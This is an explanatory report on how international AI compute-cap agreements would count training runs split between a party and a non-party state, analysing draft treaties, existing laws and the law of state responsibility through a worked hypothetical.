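# AI training runs that place part of their compute in states outside a compute agreement

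## What is a training run that sits partly outside an agreement?

An AI training run is the long computation a developer uses to produce a model from data. Governments that fear the most powerful models could agree to cap the size of that computation, much as the United States and the Soviet Union once capped the yield of their underground nuclear tests. Researchers have drafted several such agreements, but none is in force. Any of them would have to deal with developers in a state that accepts the cap who can do part of the computation on machines in a state that does not. It is unsettled whether that part would count towards the cap and which state would be responsible for it.

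In this report, a compute agreement is any treaty or similar accord that limits how much computation a developer may use to train an AI model. A party is a state that has accepted the agreement, and a non-party is a state that has not and so is not bound by it.

### How to measure a training run

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, the developer's computers feed it text split into tokens, which are short words or parts of words. The model predicts each next token, and the computers measure the error and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it. After trillions of tokens, the predictions are good enough to be useful, and the developer keeps the final parameters as the model.

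All of this is arithmetic. One addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the size of a run is the total count of such operations. Engineers estimate it with a rule of thumb:

training compute (in FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Running the token forward through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two operations. Working backwards from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, or four. The rule leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, and for a model that uses only a fraction of its parameters on each token, the parameter count should include only that fraction. The rule is close enough for a legal limit. It has no term for location, since a token takes the same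 number of operations in any country.

A threshold is the number of FLOP above which an agreement or a law bans a run or requires a report. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and it puts extra duties on the developer. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examined how states could check each other's compliance with this kind of limit. They chose training compute because the size of a run is sometimes a proxy for the risk of the resulting model, because much AI research and policy already focuses on it, and because it let them categorise the possible methods of checking clearly. They do not think compute is the ideal thing to regulate. They would prefer states to approve a project based on a safety case (a reasoned argument that a particular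 system is safe), but they judge the science too immature for that. They also acknowledge that limits may one day have to cover later stages of training and the everyday use of models.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codifies the general rules for treaties, provides in Article 34 that a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without that state's consent. A non-party to a compute agreement would therefore have no duty under it to count FLOP, report a data centre or let inspectors in. Scher and Thiergart conclude that states could probably verify many agreements on AI, but only with some participation from the countries under observation, which a non-party has not promised. A state that joined the agreement remains bound by it. How far its duties apply abroad depends on the wording it accepted and on the general law of state responsibility.

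### Training across distant sites

Until recently, the chips for a large run had to be in one place because they exchange results almost constantly over very fast links. Developers can now spread the work across several sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the data. The sites occasionally exchange their updates, merge them into one common version and continue training from it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes newer methods in which the sites exchange far less data than before, so slower connections over longer distances are enough. Training this way is somewhat less efficient than training at a single site. A node is a group of chips at one site that takes part in such a run, and the host state is the state where the node is located.

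Evidence that training across separate sites works comes from two kinds of project. OpenAI and Google each combined several data centres, to train GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 respectively, but neither has disclosed how far apart the data centres were. Start-ups such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research used chips on different continents to train much smaller models, of around 10 billion parameters. Those models scored below others of similar size. Kryś and colleagues are unsure how to interpret the gap, since the start-ups mainly wanted to show that such training was possible. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) were more confident in *Pooling Europe's compute*, a July 2026 study for the research organisation RAND. They found that the techniques had matured rapidly since 2023 and could let Europe pool chips now scattered across clusters too small for frontier work.

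The RAND study also gives ordinary reasons for a developer to train across a border. The main one is power, since utilities are more willing to connect several smaller sites than one enormous one, and the developer can apply through several national queues at once. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele cite as a further advantage that spreading out the sites makes it easier to include countries outside the European Union. If the EU states joined a compute agreement and one of those neighbours did not, a developer could place part of a run outside the agreement without intending to evade it, and a rule that applied only to deliberate evasion would not cover that run.

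Kryś and colleagues call training "distributed" when a central organisation coordinates it, and "decentralised" when volunteers contribute machines and no one is in charge. In a decentralised run, there may be no one for a state to hold to account. The concern here is with distributed runs, specifically those we can call party-directed, in which a state that is party to the agreement, or a company under its authority, decides on the design, when training starts and how the model is used, wherever the chips are.

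### Party P and non-party N

An invented case makes the problem concrete. Party P has accepted a cap of 10^24 FLOP on any one model. A developer in P trains a model with 50 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb this takes

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12) = 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP,

half as much again as the cap allows. The developer has 3 trillion of the tokens processed at a node in P and the other 2 trillion at a node in N, a state that never joined.

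| Place | Tokens | FLOP | Share of the cap | H100 chips for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party P | 3 trillion | 9 × 10^23 | 90% | 293 |
| Non-party N | 2 trillion | 6 × 10^23 | 60% | 195 |
| Whole run | 5 trillion | 1.5 × 10^24 | 150% | 488 |

The chip numbers assume Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor that peaks at 989 trillion operations a second (989 TFLOP/s) in the number format common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the calculation assumes an average speed of 40% of the peak. Over 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, one chip then performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations. The last column divides each node's FLOP by that figure. For simplicity, the example ignores the efficiency lost by splitting the run, which would mean that both nodes need somewhat more chips or more time.

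These numbers are small by industry standards. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele estimate that at the beginning of 2026 Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation (a unit that converts other chips into H100s by performance) and the United States had roughly 1.4 million. The node in N would be less than 0.2% of the European figure. At a cap of 10^24 FLOP, then, even a state with far less AI compute than the leading countries could host the node.

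Whether P has broken the agreement depends on how it counts compute. A territorial count includes only the FLOP performed on a party's own soil, so P has used 90% of its allowance and complies. A run-based count includes all the FLOP that went into the model, wherever they were performed, so P is over the cap by half. Because the territorial count limits only the compute used at home, the total compute used to train a model depends on how much the developer can place elsewhere.

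Bringing N into the agreement would not by itself solve this problem. If both states were parties and each counted only the compute in its own territory, each count would still be under 10^24. But there would be two declarations, which somebody could add together. With N outside, the only declaration is accurate but leaves out the compute in N.

The example so far leaves out who owns the machines in N. Four variants cover the likely owners, and the number of FLOP is the same in each.

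In the agency variant, a government agency of P owns the node, so the state itself operates computers abroad. In the company variant, the owner is a private company with its seat in P, and P can regulate it and order it to stop. In the subsidiary variant, the developer sets up a company under N's law, and this local company owns the chips. P has direct authority over the parent, but the subsidiary is subject first to N's authority. In the rental variant, the developer owns nothing in N and rents computing time from a cloud firm there, so P has authority only over the developer.

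P's connection to the hardware weakens from the agency variant to the rental variant, but its developer's connection to the model stays the same. In every variant, that developer designs the run, starts it and keeps the result. It is hard to see why ownership of 195 chips should be decisive for anyone worried about what the finished model can do. Lawyers may disagree, because attribution, the legal step that treats conduct as the act of a particular state, depends on who acted and on whose authority.

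### Where governments stood in late 2026

As of December 2026, P is hypothetical because no compute agreement exists. On 12 September, though, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. President Trump dismissed the idea the next day. He conceded a need for some regulation but gave no specifics, and said he wanted to keep the lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. According to Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, even Amodei conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might not be achievable.

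Other governments were more willing to discuss institutions. On 21 September, leaders and foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint appeal, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked UN members to explore a new international body that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross "capability thresholds". These thresholds refer to what a model can do, and the appeal contains no limit on compute. The United States, China and the United Kingdom were not among the signatories that day.

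The United States and China have since agreed to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the agreement on 26 September, when it was not yet clear which incidents would qualify. On 30 November, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham pledged to seek a "Manchester Compact" during the British presidency of the G20 in 2027. Its four guardrails, which do not include a compute cap, would be human control over AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and assurance that AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

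The politics matter to the example only in determining which states could be N. Scher and Thiergart suggest reading their work as an answer to how the United States and China would verify a bilateral deal. Under such a deal, every other country would be a non-party. An agreement among the signatories of the September appeal would instead leave out the United States, which has the largest stock of AI chips. Either agreement would leave many states that could host part of a run.

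Nobody has yet had to rule on a run like P's, so any prediction of the ruling has to rest on the wording of the draft agreements, the general law of state responsibility, and what states did when similar questions arose under older arms treaties.

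## What do the draft agreements count: the run, the territory or the chips?

The published drafts of a compute agreement come from researchers and campaigners, not governments. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans. Its main limit is a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the same limit that party P accepted in the example. Smaller runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval in advance. The United States and China would lead the coalition of parties and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body would receive reports and coordinate inspections.

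Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and expect negotiators to rewrite the draft. It is still worth reading closely, because a real treaty would have to settle the same questions.

### The ban on large runs

Article II of the draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". The definition does not mention where the chips are, who owns them or how many sites take part. Under Article IV, a party must not conduct a run above the threshold or permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct one. For P and N, these articles count compute by run. Both nodes adjust the parameters of one model, so their FLOP belong to one run and P is over the limit.

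P's lawyers might reply that there were two runs, because each node trains its own copy of the model between merges. On this view, the node in P ran one process of 9 × 10^23 FLOP and the node in N ran another of 6 × 10^23. But the definition also includes large-scale searches over training settings, in which a developer trains many variants of a model and compares them. If all those variants belong to one training run, then two copies that the developer keeps merging probably do too.

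The developer could instead train in P up to 9 × 10^23 FLOP and then send the model to N for the rest, but this would not help much. If the work in N continues the initial training, the two stages together exceed the main limit. If it is post-training (further training after the initial phase), a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP applies, and the work in N is six times that.

The harder problem is that Article II does not define "jurisdiction". Parts of the draft support a broad meaning. Article I refers to "borders and jurisdictions", as if the two could differ, and elsewhere Scher and colleagues write "territory" when they mean land, as in the yearly limit on inspections of suspected sites. But an appendix supports a narrow meaning, because it describes each country's task as finding the chip clusters within its borders.

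The choice matters less for the ban than it first appears, because "within its jurisdiction" describes the entity and not the run. Even if jurisdiction means only territory, the developer is in P. It designs and starts the run in all four ownership variants, whoever owns the chips in N, so an entity within P's jurisdiction conducts the run. In the agency variant the state also takes part, and the duty on the state does not mention jurisdiction.

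The subsidiary is a harder case. It exists under N's law and operates in N, so P could plausibly argue that it is not an entity within P's jurisdiction. That would help P only if the subsidiary, rather than its parent, conducted the run. A developer might try to arrange this by giving the subsidiary authority to design and start the run, with the node in P as its contractor. P would then have a better case, but Article IV also requires a party that discovers a run above the limit to report and halt it, and P could at least stop the 60% on its own soil.

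P's best counter-argument comes from Article VIII, which bars parties from funding, hosting, supervising or otherwise assisting prohibited research. Scher and colleagues explain that they listed so many verbs to deal with research split between jurisdictions, such as when a company in one jurisdiction has an employee in a second who remotely operates chips in a third. This is very close to the case of P and N, yet Article IV has no matching list for training. P could argue that the drafters knew how to cover split activity and chose not to do so for training.

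The opposite inference seems better. Research consists of many small contributions, such as teaching or publishing, which a ban on "conducting" it might miss. A training run has a developer who starts it, so the single verb covers more of what training involves. Still, leaving this to inference would make the dispute more likely. The dispute might also never be decided, because under Article XI the Executive Council determines whether a party has violated the agreement, and its proactive decisions require consensus. If P were the United States or China, it could probably block a finding against itself.

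### What inspectors could check

The monitoring provisions are much narrower than the ban. Article V requires parties to keep every covered chip cluster "within their jurisdiction" in a declared facility. A covered chip cluster is a set of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each party submits a register of its clusters and updates it at least every 90 days. P would have to declare its node of 293 chips. The node in N has 195 chips, also far above the threshold, but N has accepted no duty to declare it.

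P's obligations are less clear for chips that its own agency or company owns in N. Here "within their jurisdiction" describes the clusters, so the meaning of "jurisdiction" matters more than it did for the ban. Scher and colleagues modeled their inspection rules on a provision of the Chemical Weapons Convention that covers places under a party's "jurisdiction or control", but they did not include "control" in Article V. P could therefore leave even a government computer off the register by arguing that the host state has jurisdiction over it.

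Article IV has a similar problem with approval. A run above 10^22 FLOP needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors "physically present at the training facility". The singular "facility" fits a run at one site. Suppose P's developer kept the 60/40 split but planned a run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP, small enough for the agreement to allow. The inspectors could enter the node in P but would need N's consent to enter the other. Without it, they could either refuse permission or approve the run after seeing only the node with 60% of the compute.

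Inspectors would still have some evidence about the rest of the run. Before a run starts, the party must hand over all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Code for a split run would contain the steps that exchange and merge updates. Article VII also allows inspectors to measure network traffic at declared clusters and to rerun declared work, and a rerun of P's share would need N's updates as inputs. This evidence could reveal a second site, but not necessarily how much computation it had performed. If P under-reported the total, inspectors would have evidence of an omission but no direct measurement of its size.

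P's part of the run might violate the agreement on its own because of the training method. Runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, and Article VIII restricts research on distributed methods that would allow the development of superintelligence outside monitored facilities. The Technical Body might well keep such methods off the list. In their notes on whistleblowers, Scher and colleagues mention runs that "use prohibited distributed training methods" as violations of Article IV. If the method in the example were off the list, P's 9 × 10^23 FLOP at home would break the agreement without counting any compute in N.

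The node in N would be hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce such agreements, estimated that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10,000 H100-equivalents. At 100 H100-equivalents, the chips fit in a 12-metre container with no noticeable external cooling. N's node would be about twice that size. Scher and colleagues encourage parties to look for dangerous AI activity in non-parties but do not require it. Their rule that a state must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours would not bind N.

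Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from misuse, bringing new chips into monitored facilities, and finding hidden ones. They assume that authorities will monitor or dismantle hidden capacity once inspectors find it. N's node doesn't fit this scheme well, because N could operate it openly and still refuse to let anyone monitor or dismantle it. Their analysis leaves out sovereignty and other legal obstacles.

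Scher and colleagues' draft allows the use of force. Article II presumes that an unauthorised run above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. If there is credible evidence of such an effort, Article XII authorises parties to take "Protective Actions", even against a non-party. These include cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. Sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council would normally come first, and any action must be necessary and proportionate. The parties could therefore claim a right to destroy the chips in N even if they had no right to count the FLOP there, though N would have agreed to neither. A milder measure, Article VI's presumption against selling chips to non-parties, might prevent such a node from being built.

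*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a procedure better suited to split runs. It has the same 10^24 limit and the same wording on jurisdiction, but developers submit their runs to a new international agency for review, and inspectors need not be present at the training facility. The agency sees the code, has supervised access to the data and receives an estimate of the total FLOP. If it does not respond within 30 days, the run can proceed. The agency could review a run at two sites without visiting either, but it would rely more heavily on the developer's own figures.

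### Whether two nodes are one cluster

Scher and colleagues' definition of a cluster could extend the monitoring across the border. Chips form a networked cluster if they stand together, if the links between machines have a total bandwidth above 25 gigabits per second, or if they "are networked to perform workloads together". The third condition has no minimum speed or maximum distance. Distributed training was designed for slow links, so a developer could easily stay under 25 gigabits per second. But the nodes in P and N would still be performing one workload together, so on a literal reading of the third condition they are a single cluster of 488 chips.

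This reading is most useful against very small sites. The developer could divide N's 195 chips among 13 sites with no more than 16 chips each, so that no site is a covered cluster by itself. Under this reading, the sites would again count as one cluster if they were joined in one training run. Scher and colleagues write that the size limit should make it difficult to train across several sets of chips that are each too small to count. They added the memory limit for the same purpose, but the related treaty text has no memory limit.

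If the two nodes are one cluster, Article V could mean that P must declare only the 293 chips within its jurisdiction. It could also mean that a cluster partly within P's jurisdiction must be housed entirely in declared facilities open to inspection. On the second reading, P would violate the agreement by letting its node join one that N kept closed to inspection, even for a run far below 10^24 FLOP. The article's purpose favours this stricter reading, since monitoring half of a cluster gives little assurance about the whole. But its wording does not go that far, and the appendix on finding clusters within a country's borders supports the first reading.

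The literal reading would also treat any computers that share a job over the internet as one cluster, including those of volunteers in different countries. Negotiators would probably narrow the condition for that reason, and their wording would determine whether P's node and N's still counted as one cluster. The Technical Body could later propose changing the definition, but either the United States or China could veto the change.

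### Limits on the finished model

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) applies its limit to the model itself. Article II would require each party to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold", which is based on the compute required to develop a system and starts at 10^24 FLOP. Systems above 10^21 FLOP would face safety regulation. Miotti wrote the first version with Akash Wasil, and the articles discussed here are the same in the revised version, which names only Miotti.

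This is also a run-based count, but it is harder to evade by using N. The finished model is above the threshold, so P must prohibit its developer from possessing it. The developer could leave the model on N's servers and answer questions from P over the internet, but that would still be use. P would have to keep the model out even if the developer had done all the training in N. Who conducted the run matters a lot under Scher and colleagues' wording, but here it would matter only for the separate ban on development.

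The treaty's provisions for checking compliance are weaker. Parties would report the amount and locations of "large concentrations of advanced hardware", but Miotti does not specify how large a concentration must be or whether a party must include its companies' chips abroad. Independent evaluators would investigate within the parties' borders, under a protocol still to be negotiated. As in the draft by Scher and colleagues, the prohibition applies to the whole model, but inspections cover only the parties' territory. P would learn the run's total compute only from the developer or from intelligence work.

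Miotti's definition of FLOP includes only operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers commonly train with shorter formats. Taken literally, the definition would exclude most of a modern run, in P as well as in N. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by counting either the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

### Counting left to safety institutes

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would require audits of models above a compute threshold. Government AI safety institutes would set the threshold and decide how to calculate it. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the states parties would have to ensure that its development paused. The paper notes a disagreement over whether to count post-training and everyday use of a model. It does not discuss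 whether to count training in states outside the treaty.

Suppose the institutes chose 10^24 FLOP. P's developer would have to submit the model to audits under a run-based count, but would have no obligations under a territorial one. Under either count, auditors could test what the model can do without entering N, because the developer has the model in P and can give them access to it.

The treaty would rely mainly on cloud companies for figures on compute, by having them report how much each customer used. This works badly for the rental variant, because a cloud firm in N would have no duty to report and P's own cloud firms would have nothing to report about N. P could make its developer disclose the total, but Scholefield and colleagues do not include that duty in their provisions.

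Their review of earlier proposals includes limits of 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. P's run would exceed the lowest limit but not the highest, whether an agreement counts only the compute used at home or the run's total. The two methods give different results only when the limit falls between those two amounts. A developer who knows the limit can therefore split the run to keep the home portion below it.

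### Limits built around hardware

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) begins with the chips. Its proposed "Compute Pause Button" would combine export controls, a global chip registry and limits built into the hardware. The paper distinguishes the total operations in a run from the speed of the machines, and mentions 10^25 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP per second as examples of limits in regulatory proposals. Reaching 10^20 FLOP per second would take about 101,000 H100s at peak speed. P's 293 chips would be far below that number, and the whole run, at 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, would be below the 10^25 FLOP limit.

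A limit built into a chip has the advantage of applying wherever the chip is. If N's H100s stopped working without a licence from an international authority, that authority would have some control over the run without inspectors in N. But a chip's count of its own operations would not be enough to apply a limit per model, because the count is the same whether the chip works alone or with 487 others. Somebody would have to know which chips worked on the same run and add up their counts. Al Ramiah and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the hardware mechanisms are not ready for use.

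*A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and others, limits both the total compute used in a training run and the speed of computation. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, it bans runs above 10^27 FLOP and speeds above 10^19 FLOP per second. It requires a licence for runs above 10^25 FLOP or speeds above 10^17 FLOP per second. The controls they list include inspectors, approval before training, customer checks by compute providers and a registry of chip locations.

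In the example, the run is below both limits on total FLOP, so a run-based count would impose no duty on P. But the speed limit of 10^17 FLOP per second is the peak speed of only about 101 H100s, and both nodes are larger than that. P's node would therefore need a licence, and so would N's if N were a party. A speed limit that applied to each site separately would encourage the developer to use more and smaller sites, so it would need something like Scher and colleagues' rule on networked clusters.

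Fewer states could fill N's role at the higher limit. A run of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP would take about 488,000 H100s for 90 days. With the same split, N would need to host 195,000 of them, more than RAND's estimate for all of Europe. Far more states could host their share of a run just above a cap of 10^24 FLOP, so drafters who choose a low cap for safety have a greater need for a clear rule on training abroad.

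### Two laws that count the whole model

Two laws already count compute by training run, although neither caps the size of a run. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for the cumulative computation used to train a model. The Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including providers established outside the EU. A developer that trained 60% of such a model in France and 40% outside the EU would have to add the two amounts.

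California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes by the developer, regardless of the state or country where the chips were located. These developers must publish certain safety information and report serious incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties.

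If P's run were ten times as large, at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the whole run would exceed the European threshold but the part in P would not. At a hundred times the original size, the same would be true of California's threshold. The developer has to know the total to plan the run, so a legislature can require the developer to report it without sending anyone to N.

A compute agreement could count compute by the run in the same way, but it would need better evidence of each run's size. Under the two laws, a developer that reports a larger run takes on more paperwork and some safety duties. Under a cap, it would have to abandon the run, and a rival state would have much more reason to doubt its figures. The laws are good evidence that a run-based count is practical to write and apply, but weaker evidence that states could verify one.

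### The three counts compared

Neither Scher and colleagues nor Miotti limit their cap to computation on a party's own territory. The count could still become territorial, mainly because monitoring would give other states reliable figures only for the part of the run in P. If they accepted those figures as the total, P could hide a run of up to C/f, where C is the cap and f is the fraction of the training done at home. For P's 60/40 split, that is about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. With only a tenth of the work at home, it is 10^25 FLOP, ten times the cap.

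A limit on chips held, meaning those that a party and its companies own, would restrict how fast P could train but not how large the model could become. P's 293 chips perform about 10^22 FLOP a day in total, so they could complete the whole run at home in 150 days. The result would also depend on who owns the chips, which the other two counts ignore. The table uses an invented limit of 400 H100s to show the effect.

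| Owner of the node in N | Run-based count, cap 10^24 FLOP | Territorial count, cap 10^24 FLOP | Limit of 400 chips held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency of P | 1.5 × 10^24: over | 9 × 10^23: within | 488: over |
| Company with its seat in P | 1.5 × 10^24: over | 9 × 10^23: within | 488: over |
| Subsidiary under N's law | 1.5 × 10^24: over | 9 × 10^23: within | 488 if the parent counts as the holder, otherwise 293 |
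| Cloud firm in N | 1.5 × 10^24: over | 9 × 10^23: within | 293: within |

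## In law, is the party state responsible for the whole run?

Under a run-based count, the run in the example exceeds the cap. That alone does not make P responsible, because a private developer designed and started the run, and a state is not automatically responsible for what its companies do.

The general rules are in the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), usually called the Articles on State Responsibility. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, wrote them. They are not a treaty, but tribunals rely on them. A 2008 ruling in a United Nations collection of decisions called them the "most authoritative statement" of the law, while a 2007 award described them as largely a restatement of custom and partly a development of it. No court has applied them to an AI training run, so the conclusions about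 P are inferences from cases about rebels, police officers, oil companies and a seized embassy.

### The two-part test

A state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct, which may be a failure to act, is attributable to the state and breaches one of its international obligations. In its commentary on the Articles, the International Law Commission (2007) treats these as separate conditions, and attribution establishes only whose act it was. For example, if P's weather service ran a forecast on computers in N, the forecast would be an act of P but would not breach any of P's international obligations.

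Under international law, a state is responsible for the acts of its organs of government and of others who act as its agents, but not for everything its nationals, residents and companies do. The run is therefore not an act of P merely because the developer has its seat in P.

Whether there is a breach depends on the treaty, since the Articles do not define what states have promised each other. Suppose that P has accepted the two duties in the draft by Scher and colleagues: not to conduct a run above the cap, and not to permit a developer under its authority to conduct one.

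### A government agency in N

Attribution is easiest when a government agency of P operates the node in N. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state, whatever the organ's function or rank. This includes regional and local bodies, and organs with a separate legal personality under the state's own law. The Commission considers it irrelevant whether an organ's activity is commercial, so the agency's conduct would still be attributable to P if it sold its computing time. The same is true if the agency's director kept the node running for longer than the ministry allowed, because under Article 7 an organ that exceeds its instructions still acts for the state, as long as it acts in its official capacity.

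P could point out that the agency works on N's territory with N's permission. In a similar case from 1977, Swiss police had carried out customs and immigration work in Liechtenstein, which had not yet joined the European Convention on Human Rights. If their conduct had been attributable only to Liechtenstein, no state could have breached the Convention. The European Commission of Human Rights allowed the complaints against Switzerland to proceed because the officers answered only to Swiss law and exercised Swiss public authority.

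The International Law Commission uses that case to show the limits of Article 6, under which an organ that one state lends to another acts for the borrowing state. P's agency would be on loan to N only if it exercised N's governmental authority, for N's purposes and under N's exclusive direction. An agency that helps train a model for P's developer meets none of these conditions.

Attributing the agency's conduct to P is still not enough to put P over the cap. The agency performed the 6 × 10^23 FLOP in N, but the private developer performed the other 9 × 10^23 in P, and Article 4 does not cover private developers. To charge P with the total, an accusing state would have to argue that the agency and the developer conducted one run together, or that P permitted a run it clearly knew about. Both arguments are strong on these facts. If the agency is also the developer, the accusing state needs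 neither argument, because all 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP are P's own conduct.

### A private company and the control tests

If a private company owns the node, Article 5 is the next possibility. It attributes to a state the conduct of bodies that the state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a security firm that guards prisoners. The Commission calls this a narrow category. A railway company with police powers acts for the state when it uses those powers, but not when it sells tickets. Training a commercial model is much closer to selling tickets. A licence from P would not change this, because the law must empower the company to exercise public authority, not merely permit the training. However, the regulator that grants the licence is an organ of P, so its decision is an act of P.

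Article 8 is more promising for the accuser. It covers private persons who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control, and any one of the three is enough. Their activity need not be governmental, and the Commission's examples include people whom a state instructs to carry out missions abroad. If P's defence ministry ordered a 50-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion tokens at the two nodes, the whole run would be an act of P.

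A vaguer order is harder to judge. A state that gives lawful instructions is not generally responsible if a private person carries them out unlawfully. If the ministry asked only for "a competitive language model", P could argue that the developer chose to exceed the cap. A tribunal would ask whether that choice was incidental to the task or clearly went beyond it. That argument would be weak if no model trained within the cap could have met the ministry's specification.

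If a state did not order the conduct, its responsibility depends on how much control it had, and international courts have disagreed about how much is necessary. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) considered the contras, rebels who fought Nicaragua's government with American money and support. The Court held the United States responsible for its own support, but not for everything the contras did. It would have treated the rebels' abuses as American acts only if the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

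The Appeals Chamber of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found this too strict in *Tadić* (1999). For organised armed groups it required only "overall control", meaning that the state finances and equips the group and helps to plan and supervise its military operations. The state need not order each operation. The Commission pointed out that *Tadić* concerned an individual's criminal guilt and the applicable laws of war, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether a state was responsible.

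In *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007), Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice kept effective control as the test for state responsibility and rejected overall control as too loose. The effective control test requires control over each operation in which violations occurred. Separately, the Court held that a group so dependent on a state that it is merely the state's instrument counts as a state organ, which makes the state responsible for all the group's conduct. Serbia had given the Bosnian Serb forces considerable military and financial support, but the Court did not find that they were completely dependent on Serbia, or that Serbia had instructed or effectively controlled the massacre at Srebrenica.

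| Test | What the judges required | What it would take in P |
|---|---|---|
| Complete dependence (*Nicaragua*, *Bosnia Genocide*) | The group has no real autonomy from the state | The government makes the developer's decisions for it, so that everything the developer does is an act of P |
| Effective control (*Nicaragua*, *Bosnia Genocide*) | The state controls the specific operation in which the violation occurs | The government controls this run, for example by deciding its size, its start or the use of N |
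| Overall control (*Tadić*) | The state finances and equips the group and helps to plan and supervise its operations | The government funds the developer, supplies chips and helps to plan and supervise its training programme, without ordering this run |

Suppose P's government pays for the developer's data centres, owns 40% of its shares and has officials on the committee that reviews its training plans. This might amount to overall control, but it would be effective control of the run only if the committee decided something important about it. An international court would probably apply the effective control test, which is stricter and which the ICJ has used twice for state responsibility. The overall control test from *Tadić* also might not cover a company, because the Chamber designed it for groups with a military structure and required specific instructions when individuals acted alone.

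The shares would prove little by themselves. In a 1987 case, the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal declined to hold Iran responsible for its national oil company's seizure of property, because nobody had proved that the state used its ownership to direct the seizure. In other cases it did hold Iran responsible, on evidence that the state had used its ownership or control to achieve a particular result. An accuser would need similar evidence about this run, such as minutes or messages, and most of it would be in P's files. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the ICJ let a state rely more on inference when the other side had exclusive control of the territory where the evidence was. P's accuser could ask for the same latitude.

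### A subsidiary or a rented node

The subsidiary puts another company between P's government and the chips. International law generally treats companies as separate from their owners, but the Commission notes an exception where this separation, or "corporate veil", is used for fraud or evasion. If the developer created the subsidiary only to stay under the cap, a tribunal might disregard the veil and treat the subsidiary's conduct as the developer's. To attribute that conduct to P, the accuser would still have to show that P instructed or controlled the developer.

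In the rental variant, a tribunal would look at the developer's link to P, as in the company variant, because the developer decides what the cloud firm's machines compute. It therefore matters less that the cloud firm has no connection to P's government. The answer would be much the same if N's government owned the cloud firm, because P would be renting a service, and Article 6 applies only when the borrowed organ exercises the borrower's governmental authority.

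A private run could also become an act of P afterwards, because Article 11 treats conduct as a state's own if the state acknowledges and adopts it. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders approved the occupation and decided to prolong it. The ICJ held that this made the continuing occupation an act of Iran.

The Commission distinguishes adoption from mere support. A speech by P's president congratulating the developer would be support. If the government took over the project halfway through and continued it at both nodes, that would be adoption. A ministry buying access to the finished model is probably closer to support, because a customer does not normally take responsibility for how the supplier made a product. Adoption can be partial, so P might accept the work at home as its own and disclaim the work in N.

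### Why P is not an accomplice of N

P is not responsible for aiding or directing N, because N never accepted the cap and so breaches nothing by hosting the node. Article 16 makes a state responsible for knowingly aiding another state's wrongful act, and Article 17 for directing and controlling one, so both require a wrongful act by N.

For the same reason, N is not responsible for assisting P. Under Article 16, a state that helps another break an obligation is responsible only if it would have breached an obligation of its own by doing the same thing, and N would not have.

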